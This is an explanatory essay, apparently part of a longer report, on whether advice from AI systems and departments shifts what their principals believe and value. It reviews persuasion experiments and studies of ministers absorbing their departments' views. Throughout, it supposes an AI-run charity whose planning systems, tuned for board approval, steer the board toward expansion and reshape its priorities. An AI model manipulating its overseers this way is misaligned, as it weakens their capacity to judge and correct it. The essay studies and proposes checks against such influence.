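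Paying for advice may also increase its influence. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, gave 88 participants other people's answers to history questions, sometimes free and sometimes for a compulsory $4. Participants gave free advice an average weight of 0.42 and paid advice of the same quality 0.62. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so the finding needs independent support. Two earlier experiments by other researchers provide some, as they found that people make more use of expert advice they have paid for. A board that has spent heavily on its AI systems may likewise feel that their advice is worth following.

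### When the advice comes first

In all these experiments the judge has an opinion before the advice arrives, unlike a board member who opens the board papers without having thought about the budget.

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, showed some students an adviser's date for a historical event and asked what they would have guessed if they had not seen it. Their median answer was 20 years from the adviser's date, compared with 55 years among students who answered before seeing it. Although the students who saw the date first were trying to give it no weight, the difference is what would result if each of them had shifted 64% of the way toward it.

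Seeing the advice first also made people trust it more. In another of their experiments, students judged how likely it was that the right year fell within a set range around the adviser's date. The average was 48% among those who had answered before seeing the advice and 53% among those who had seen the advice first. Both groups had the same information when they made this judgement, and the range contained the right year less than 19% of the time. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. Seeing the advice moves a person's own view closer to it, and the person then takes the agreement as a sign that the advice is good. A board member who reads "80 million" and thinks "that's about what I would have said" may be making this mistake.

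Having no opinion can be an advantage when there are several independent advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked people to estimate the calories in various foods. Some participants knew the food, made their own estimate and then saw five other people's. Others saw six people's estimates but only a code letter for the food, so they could not form a view of their own. The second group was less confident but more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76, because they weighed the estimates more evenly.

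Six papers by the same organization amount to one adviser, so they would not give the charity's board this benefit. A member with no view of her own would have nothing to compare with the organization's figure. Writing down a budget before opening the papers takes a minute and gives her, and any auditor, a first estimate to compare with the final one.

### The same advice every quarter

The board that moved halfway towards 80 at every meeting gave the organization's advice a weight of 0.5. If the weight is 0.4 and the organization repeats its advice each quarter without adding evidence, the board's figure rises from 40 to 56, then to 65.6 and 71.4, and is above 79 after two years. With Yaniv's weight of 0.27, the figure would be nearly 77 after two years, so even a sceptical board ends up close to the organization's figure if the advice is repeated for long enough.

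This is an illustration, not a finding. Judge-advisor experiments usually give each piece of advice once, and a board reasoning correctly would give no further weight to a figure it had already considered. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and reported in 2021 that belief in the statements kept rising, but by less with each repetition. If the weight of the charity's advice halved every quarter, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 and so on, the board's figure would level off at about 64.

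People can also tire of repeated advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of different personal finance decisions with help from an AI adviser. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the series went on, even though the advice was always sound.

Unlike these participants, a board starts its second-quarter meeting from 56, a figure the organization has already influenced. Members will remember 56 as their own view and, because people tend to favour their own opinions, will defend it.

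### Telling people about a conflict of interest

One proposed remedy is to make advisers disclose their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw the jars briefly from a distance, while their advisers could examine them closely. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others earned more when their estimator guessed high.

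Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more from high guesses suggested about $20 when estimators did not know of the conflict and about $24 when they did. Estimators in these three groups guessed about $14, $17 and $18. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice more, but advisers' exaggeration grew by even more, so estimators ended up worse off and advisers better off. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers expected estimators to discount their advice and felt freer to exaggerate once estimators had been warned.

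In experiments reported in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Board members may feel less awkward refusing software, but refusing could be awkward again if a human chief executive presents the software's plan.

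Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose often turned down the conflicting payment and then gave less biased advice. Outside the laboratory, disclosure alone may do very little. In a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, researchers told patients about their doctors' payments from industry. The patients knew more afterwards, but they trusted their doctors as much as before and kept their appointments.

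An AI-run charity could tell its board every year that its planning systems tend to favour expansion. On this evidence, the board would probably make too little allowance for this bias, and the disclosure would do more good if it led someone to correct the systems.

### Human and AI advisers

Studies have found that people sometimes reject advice from algorithms and sometimes prefer it to advice from other people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it even when it outperformed a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described "algorithm appreciation". Their participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice. On average, they moved their estimates about 45% of the way toward the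 advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and about 30% when they thought it came from other people. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

Recent studies show that people can overvalue algorithmic advice. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants share-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. People offered the most for the algorithms' forecasts and relied on them as heavily as on the experts', although the algorithms were no more accurate.

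An AI adviser may gain influence by sometimes keeping quiet. Wolczynski and colleagues compared an adviser that commented on every decision with one that abstained on some and explained that it advised selectively. Self-rated experts accepted more of the selective adviser's recommendations, apparently because they found it less tiring. People who rated their expertise low tended to accept fewer. The abstentions were random and the quality of the advice was held constant, so the experts were not responding to better advice. A charity that left minor items to its board's judgment might find the board more willing to accept its figure for expansion.

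### Executives, officials and doctors

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. Researchers have rarely run such experiments on sitting ministers, commanders or whole boards. Studies of professionals have produced conflicting results.

In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. The participants forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and made worse forecasts than the discussion group. Because the experiment covered only one company and one month, the accuracy result may be partly luck, but the change in the participants' outlook does not depend on the actual price.

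Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency among American national security professionals, who gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and made less accurate forecasts as a result. Wolczynski and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. In a study of three hospital departments, radiologists in two stopped using the AI's input because they found it too burdensome.

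Professionals may resist advice in their own specialty but accept it on other subjects. A surgeon on the charity's board might reject the organization's view of operating theatres but accept its forecast of construction costs without question.

### Facts and aims

Participants in nearly all these experiments estimate facts, such as a date or a future price, but a budget also depends on what the board is trying to achieve. Suppose the board's 40 million was meant to pay for 20 clinics at 2 million each. If the board moves to 56 million, it may expect the 20 clinics to cost 2.8 million each, or it may want 28 clinics at the old price. The weight of advice is 0.4 in both cases.

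The board can often reasonably defer to the organization on cost, because the organization knows more about building and the invoices will eventually show whether it was right. There is no comparable check on whether the board should want 28 clinics. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, similarly point out that researchers usually identify overreliance on language models by checking whether people accepted a wrong answer, which is much harder for ethical judgments or life choices that have no agreed right answer.

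The category of subjective or uncertain questions, which has an average weight of 0.55, includes forecasts and service ratings, which are not aims. The average therefore doesn't show that people defer even more about aims than about facts. Lyn Van Swol found in 2011 that people took more advice on difficult factual questions than on matters of personal taste. A board's aims also differ from taste, since members have to justify them to others.

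Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come closer to the question of aims. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, with replies from three AI advisers. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option, for example by arguing that the promotion's extra pay would be a way to care for the children.

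Participants most often chose to ask the third adviser, in 40% of cases, perhaps because they wanted to hear a challenge. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. Park and colleagues recorded which adviser people wanted, not whether anyone changed their decision. Still, people were willing to listen to an adviser that used their own values to argue against what those values seemed to favour. The charity's organization could make the same kind of argument to a board that cares about quality, by saying that only a larger network can attract good doctors.

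An auditor can partly separate facts from aims by asking the board, before and after the briefing, how many clinics it wants and what it expects each one to cost. If only the expected cost has changed, the auditor can check it against builders' quotes. If the board now wants 28 clinics, the auditor can check any new factual claim members cite as their reason, such as that eight more villages have no doctor.

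## Does talking with AI systems change what people value?

Researchers have also measured people's moral judgments, political attitudes and values before and after a conversation with a chatbot. An attitude concerns one subject, such as a particular tax. Values, as psychologists use the word, are broad goals, such as achievement or security, that guide a person across many situations. A board changes an attitude when it comes to favour one new clinic, and changes its values when it comes to care more about growth than about quality of care.

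### Moral judgments two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again.

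For four of the acts, the researchers had told the chatbot to shift the participant's rating without revealing this aim. It argued for a stricter judgment if the first rating was below 5, a more lenient one if the rating was above 5, and a randomly chosen direction if the rating was exactly 5. For the other four acts, a control chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts a third time.

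The table shows the average ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions on different acts.

| Conversation | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral subject | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The immediate change was 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) towards strictness and 0.74 towards leniency. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. After two weeks, the change towards leniency was 1.04, and the change towards strictness was 2.07 in the abstract but 2.27 in the main text. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ reliably.

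The immediate shift is better established than its persistence. The chatbot always argued against the participant's first judgment, so it pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues found no such drift within the session, but over the two weeks, ratings of the control acts that people had first rated above 5 also fell, so persuasion probably doesn't explain all of the later change. Because the control conversations were about things like pets, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes.

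Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders did not consistently follow the chatbot. They rated the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the influence.

### A shift that was gone by the next task

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly and told their chatbots not to recommend anything. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that set personal interests against duties to others. In one, someone has to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

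Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with those who read the summary, those who talked with a chatbot moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). They mainly gave more weight to getting ahead, while their stated concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had disappeared.

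Models from three companies produced nearly the same shift, so a board that compared advice from two vendors might not notice the shift. People who rated their chatbot highly were not detectably more affected than others.

The two experiments measured different things, which may be why one effect lasted and the other didn't. Teng's participants heard reasons for judging a particular act differently and later judged the same act again. Someone who remembered the reasons, or just their last rating, would give a similar answer. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and new questions, so the shift could last only if it carried over to another subject. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation briefly made some values more prominent without changing how people ranked their values overall, which usually takes years. But they also cite a 30-minute exercise aimed at particular values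 that still had detectable effects four weeks later. A shift in values may therefore last longer when someone is trying to produce it.

Even a brief shift in values matters if the principal makes a decision while it lasts. If the charity's board votes to expand an hour after discussing it with the planning system, the building contracts will bind the charity for years, even if members' priorities return to normal later that day.

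### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People who use AI to help them write may absorb its views. In Rahman's experiment, participants' written advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations with the chatbot. Rahman and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people wrote about a public debate with help from an assistant biased towards one side. Both their text and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned towards that side.

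*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a 2026 paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reported that participants' attitudes shifted even when the researchers warned them about the bias beforehand. Most participants were unaware of the influence. An interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

One possible reason is that people infer their views partly from what they have written. People in the Swedish choice blindness experiments also moved further towards an altered answer when they argued for it. A board member who uses the charity's software to draft a letter to donors about expansion may therefore become more committed to expansion. A warning would probably not prevent this, but she could write the first draft herself.

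### Debaters, canvassers and a one-pound bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to persuade by giving information and did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

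The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further, professional canvassers 6.9, randomly chosen online workers 4.7 and the AI models about 12.9. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying its methods, they reached 9.7 points, still about four points behind the AI.

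The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, averaging about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

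Much of the shift in people's views may therefore reflect new beliefs about the policies, with no change in values. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart. A board therefore has reason to ask for short papers and have someone check them, although a short paper could still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

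Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Advice without an instruction to persuade

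*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also studied charitable giving, but its advisers had no instructions to persuade anyone. Participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they were talking with an AI or a person.

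Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and the AI as more trustworthy. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The results are also compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10, so they don't rule out an effect.

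The model affirmed what participants planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But in conversations where it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers. Auditors who test a planning system by questioning it alone could therefore be misled about what it tells the board.

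The researchers gave the AI very different tasks in these experiments.

| What participants did | What the researchers told the AI to do | Change right after | Change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated immoral acts | Shift the rating without saying so | 0.4 to 1.3 points on a 9-point scale | Still present after two weeks |
| Advised on dilemmas | Help people think, without recommending anything | 0.3 to 0.4 points on a 6-point scale | None detected by the next task |
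| Rated policies | Persuade by giving information | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after about ten months |
| Gave from a £1 bonus | Persuade people to donate | 21 pence more | None detected after 4.5 months |
| Divided a £97 prize | Give advice | None detected | Not measured |

The instruction to persuade probably explains much of the contrast between the two donation experiments, but they also differed in other ways. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, and people who received advice about the £97 had stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Knowing that the adviser was an AI probably mattered less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

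An AI-run charity may fall between these cases. Nobody has told its systems to persuade the board, but tuning them to write papers that the board approves without queries rewards persuasion. Rahman's results suggest that a system can influence people's priorities even when it hasn't been told to persuade them and makes no recommendation.

### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. Using language models to classify the conversations, they looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort a user's judgment or actions:

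- reality distortion, where the user could come away with false beliefs
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments over to the AI
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

Severe potential for each kind appeared in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

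Sharma and colleagues also found signs that distortion had actually happened, with distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent messages the AI had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments.

Their method could hardly have found a user whose values had changed, because they examined each conversation separately and couldn't see what the user had valued a year earlier. They could identify a distorted value judgment only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation. But someone whose values have changed has nothing to regret by their new standards. The charity's board sincerely moved from 40 million to nearly 80 million, so it would not complain to its planning system that its priorities were wrong.

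A separate sample of user-rated conversations supports this explanation. The classifiers did flag distorted value judgments there, and users rated those conversations much lower than average. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret, which was often one of the signs the classifiers looked for. The method therefore mainly detects people who notice the influence and object to it.

In the same sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three kinds. Approval can therefore be high where the risk of influence is also high. This doesn't prove that users prefer distortion, because people chose whether to leave a rating and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to predict which replies people prefer did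 not reliably favour the safer ones. If a charity trained its systems on its board's ratings, the ratings might not discourage such influence.

### From strangers to principals

The experiments show that a short conversation with an AI can change people's attitudes and judgments of particular cases. The evidence for lasting changes in values is much weaker, because only one of the experiments measured broad values, and the shift it found disappeared within the session. All the experiments studied strangers talking with an AI for a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question, so any conclusion about principals who receive AI briefings every day for years is partly guesswork.

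Repetition is the strongest reason to expect larger effects. In Hackenburg's experiments, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after roughly ten months. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 82% would remain from one month to the next. Suppose a monthly briefing moves a board by only 2 points out of 100, and each shift fades at that rate. Within about two years, the board would be roughly 11 points from its original position just after each briefing and 9 points from it just before the next. A weak influence repeated monthly could keep the board almost as far from its original position as one conversation with a strong persuader briefly moved people. This calculation assumes that every briefing has the same effect, but people may grow tired of an argument or shift less as they near the end of the scale.

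Dependence may also strengthen the influence. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of distortion among users who relied heavily on the AI or treated it as an authority. This is only a correlation, and many of those users were in distress, unlike most board members. But a minister who can no longer get figures or drafts from anyone else has little to compare the AI's account with.

Expertise should give principals some protection, but perhaps not much. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. High stakes may also make principals more careful than someone deciding what to do with a £1 bonus, though members of parliament were about as sensitive to the wording of a choice as other citizens.

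Colleagues are probably a better protection. Participants in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time, whereas a minister also hears from aides, opponents and journalists. Hackenburg et al. note that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. Old colleagues might therefore be as persuasive as the AI, provided the organization still employs some.

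Principals' attitudes to particular plans will probably shift more, and for longer, than these experiments suggest, because the briefings continue. It is much less certain that their broader values will shift too. The charity's board could guard against temporary effects by waiting a week after a briefing before it votes. To check for lasting effects, members could complete a values questionnaire before the systems arrive and every year afterward, at times well away from any briefing. A change in their answers would not show what caused it, because people's values also change through experience, but it would show the board which changes to investigate.

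## Do political appointees come to want what their departments want?

The chatbot experiments lasted minutes, but a minister or agency head may spend years with one organization that briefs them, plans their day and drafts their letters. Presidents and prime ministers have long complained that the people they send to lead a department end up speaking for it. Charles Dawes, the first director of the US budget bureau, is said to have called cabinet members the president's natural enemies because each is in charge of spending.

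John Ehrlichman, Richard Nixon's domestic policy adviser, said the administration's appointees "go off and marry the natives". In *A Government of Strangers*, Heclo (1977) examined this complaint through interviews with about 200 appointees and career officials in Washington. He found that appointees arrive as strangers to their departments and to each other, and that many leave within about two years. They can achieve little without career officials, who know how the department works. Heclo thought appointees lost control if they simply went along with their officials or treated them as enemies. He recommended that appointees cooperate with officials, but only as long as the officials kept earning it.

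According to Lewis (2009), Nixon began by trusting his appointees. He publicly let cabinet secretaries choose their own subordinates and tried to involve appointees in White House working groups. When this didn't make the departments as responsive as he wanted, he asked all his appointees to offer their resignations after his re-election in 1972, and he moved trusted White House aides into senior departmental posts. The Watergate scandal soon cut this effort short.

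The episode shows that a president believed his appointees had come to side with their departments, but he may have misjudged them. Secretaries who choose their own deputies may pick people who already sympathize with the department's work, so those deputies can side with the department without having changed their minds.

### Briefings, diaries and draft replies

New ministers depend on officials for almost everything. The Parliament of Australia lecture *Learning to Be a Minister* (2011) quotes a minister who returned from being sworn in to find a man removing the office fridge because it belonged to another department. Few new ministers know their subject, and they can spend their first months studying material the department has chosen.

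Richard Crossman, who became Britain's housing minister in 1964, wrote in his diary that his office felt like a padded cell. He kept receiving notes suggesting what he should do, and he realized that officials had already agreed on the suggestions among themselves.

Officials in the minister's private office manage the diary. If they give hospital managers a morning and the finance ministry ten minutes, the minister hears the case for hospitals in much more detail. The minister sees the same officials every day and comes to like many of them, but may meet the prime minister mostly in large meetings.

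Officials draft the minister's letters and parliamentary answers, which the minister then has to defend in public. A minister may come to believe a position by arguing for it, as people did in the Swedish choice blindness experiments.

Ministers also share the credit when the department succeeds. Herzog and Mikhaylov (2019), in *Intra-cabinet politics and fiscal governance in times of austerity*, quote an Irish official on what new ministers hear about budget talks: "if you cannot protect your department budget you are not a good minister."

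Ministers still make their own choices under these pressures. ANZSOG, a school for public officials in Australia and New Zealand, describes new ministers as working out what kind of minister to be, including whether to assert their own priorities in the first few months. Some of the British ministers interviewed by the Institute for Government (2026) suspected that their private office did not always support them. Ministers also influence their departments. Using data from 1980 to 2014, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll found that Dutch ministries changed their internal structure when their political heads changed.

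### Drift without a change of heart

*Cabinet Reshuffles and Ministerial Drift* (Indridason and Kam 2008) explains why prime ministers move ministers between jobs even though each new minister has to learn the work. In the paper's model, ministers' aims differ from the prime minister's, and ministers can use their departments to pursue their own aims. This is a moral hazard problem, meaning that a minister can act against the prime minister's interests because the prime minister cannot fully observe what the minister does.

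Hansen, Klemmensen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Portfolio Saliency and Ministerial Turnover* that a prime minister has trouble detecting even large departures by ministers from the party's programme. She can make these departures less attractive by reshuffling often, because a minister's successor will then enjoy the benefits.

Suppose a health minister can overspend on a hospital that opens in two years. He values the credit at 10 if he is still in office then, and the immediate quarrel with the prime minister at −6. If his chance of being moved in any year is *q*, his expected gain from overspending is 10(1 − *q*)² − 6. This is 2.1 when *q* is 10%, so he overspends, but about −0.4 when *q* is 25%, so he doesn't.

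The minister wants the same things in both cases, so a minister can drift toward his department's position without being captured. If he had come to believe that the region needed the hospital, he would want it built whoever opened it, and the threat of a move would deter him much less. Reshuffles should therefore work better against ministers who want credit than against those who have come to share their department's view.

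Indridason and Kam offer only a preliminary test of their theory, and prime ministers often reshuffle for other reasons, such as shifting blame or weakening rivals. Hansen and colleagues found that in Denmark, Norway and Sweden after the Second World War, ministers in the most important posts were less likely to lose them, especially when the government's popularity was falling. Huber and Martinez-Gallardo (2008), in *Replacing Cabinet Ministers*, likewise found fewer changes in the top two posts across 19 democracies. If drift toward their departments' views were the main reason for reshuffles, one might expect prime ministers to move these powerful ministers more often, since they can drift furthest. Prime ministers may keep them because they vetted them more carefully or are afraid to offend them.

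### Measuring where appointees stand

In *The Lengthened Shadow of Another Institution?* (2011), Bertelli and Grose estimated the political positions of US presidents, members of Congress and department heads between 1991 and 2004 on one scale. They searched thousands of pages of congressional testimony for department heads' positions on important bills, then treated those positions somewhat like votes. They concluded that the executive branch is ideologically diverse, which casts doubt on the common assumption that departments share the president's position.

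This diversity is compatible with capture but doesn't establish it. To please part of his party, a president may choose a secretary who disagrees with him. The White House budget office normally clears testimony in advance, so some disagreements may not appear in the record.

Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues (2012) asked 7,448 federal executives in 2007 and 2008 how they would have voted on bills before Congress. About 2,300 took part, 259 of them political appointees, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Political Ideologies of Federal Bureaucrats* (2011). The average appointee was more conservative than the average career official, as one would expect under George W. Bush. Appointees as a group had therefore not adopted their officials' general politics by late in his second term. But many had probably arrived recently, and an appointee can remain conservative while coming to want a larger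 budget for the coast guard.

Herzog and Mikhaylov come closer to measuring what ministers want from the budget. They compared the words in Irish ministers' budget speeches from 1999 to 2013 with the words of the prime minister and the finance minister. Despite party discipline, ministers held clearly different positions. In some models, a minister who stood one standard deviation further from the finance minister received about €32.5 million less for capital projects such as roads and hospitals, or 6.6% of an average department's capital spending. During the economic crisis, closeness to the prime minister mattered more.

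Herzog and Mikhaylov's study tests how ministers' positions relate to money. It doesn't test whether ministers move towards their departments the longer they stay. They also warn that speeches don't reveal true beliefs and that budget decisions may have influenced what ministers said. Departmental officials may also have drafted the speeches, in which case the study's measure of what ministers want partly reflects their departments' views.

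### Four explanations for the same speech

There are at least four reasons a health secretary might argue for more hospitals, and they predict different things about her views before, during and after her time in office.

| Explanation | Before appointment | In office | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president chose a sympathizer | Already favours hospitals | Little change | Little change |
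| The job rewards advocacy | No special sympathy | Argues for hospitals | Returns to her earlier view |
| She learned something | No special sympathy | Changes her view and can give the facts | Keeps the new view, and outsiders with her earlier values who learn the facts tend to agree |
| Her wishes changed | No special sympathy | Changes her view | Keeps the new view, but such outsiders often don't agree |

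Research on the European Commission, which people often accuse of turning national officials into enthusiasts for European integration, gives some support to selection. In a 2005 article, the political scientist Liesbet Hooghe used surveys of top Commission officials and found that their support for integration owed more to experiences outside the Commission than to time spent inside it. These were senior officials, not ministers, but the finding is a reason not to assume that everyone who supports an organization's goals came to do so by working there.

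Incentives alone can also produce a lot of advocacy. Democratic Audit's *A number of factors determine Cabinet size* points out that as a cabinet grows, each minister bears less of the cost of spending. Suppose a programme brings a minister's supporters benefits worth 10 million and costs taxpayers 30 million. If 20 ministers share the blame equally, she is blamed for only 1.5 million of the cost, so she has a reason to fight for the programme even if she privately thinks it wasteful.

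Learning is harder to rule out because, as ANZSOG notes, ministers don't necessarily know precisely what they want to do with a department when they arrive. A minister who forms her first view of hospital staffing in office had no earlier view to keep or abandon, and what the department taught her may be accurate.

Herzog and Mikhaylov mention Hans Apel, a working-class Social Democrat who became an ardent defender of West Germany's defence ministry. He was one of only two Social Democrats in parliament to vote for stationing American missiles in the country. If they mean parliament's main vote on the missiles, in November 1983, Apel had left the ministry about a year earlier, so the incentives of the job can't fully explain his position. He may have come to share the ministry's views, or he may have learned things about Soviet forces that his colleagues didn't know.

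To separate the explanations, researchers would need to question the same people about both facts and aims before appointment, several times in office and after they leave. People moved between departments would be especially useful, because their answers could show whether their aims change with the portfolio. Frederik Hjorth of the University of Copenhagen used part of this design to study language, analysing almost 1.5 million snippets of Danish parliamentary speeches over three decades (University of Copenhagen, 2025). Politicians' language became more complex when they entered government and simpler again when they left, so the role seems to explain the change better than lasting habits do. Nobody seems to have done the same for what appointees want, so the strong claim that departments change their leaders' wishes remains plausible but unproven.

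### Rotation, short tenure and loyalists

An old remedy is to move people on before they become attached. Foreign ministries move diplomats every few years partly so that they don't start to represent their host country's interests. But each move discards what the person has learned about the post, while the permanent staff keep their knowledge. The Institute for Government says high turnover makes it harder to get things done, because new ministers have to learn the brief and build relationships. *Cabinet reshuffles and parliamentary no-confidence motions* cites earlier work suggesting that reshuffles, which are supposed to strengthen a government's political control of its officials, can reduce it.

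A president can also appoint more loyalists, as Nixon tried to do. *Political Public Administration*, a 1985 critique, describes an essay in which Michael Sanera told appointees not to trust many career civil servants. An appointee who follows this advice may avoid capture, but will hear less from the civil servants who know why the last reform failed.

David Lewis's 2008 book, *The Politics of Presidential Appointments*, provides the best-known evidence on whether political appointees run programmes less competently. Lewis found that George W. Bush's budget office gave lower grades on average to federal programmes run by political appointees than to those run by career managers. In related work, he found that appointees tended to have more education and more experience of managing private organizations, but that career managers had spent longer in their agencies, which was associated with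 better grades. Presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, which would explain part of the gap. Still, Bush's own budget office had little reason to mark down his appointees.

More appointees don't always mean more control. Presidents give some jobs to supporters as a reward, and Lewis (2009) calls for more research on this kind of patronage. Brookings' *Amateur Government* argues that Americans demand licences from plumbers but apply almost no professional standards when choosing the people who run federal agencies. Ministers can also bring in personal advisers from outside, which adds another source of advice without replacing experienced managers.

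### An AI-run department

The principals of an AI-run organization would face most of the pressures that ministers face, from having their diaries managed to getting credit for successes. Unlike officials, the AI systems would have no careers to protect, but tuning them to win approval easily could create a similar pressure to persuade their principals.

The main difference between a minister and the clinic charity's board is that the minister answers to a prime minister, who may notice that the minister has changed and can move him. That protection remains if the minister directs an AI-run agency. The board is at the top of its organization, so if its wishes follow the charity's plans, perhaps only a regulator or the donors could object, and they may rely on the charity's reports.

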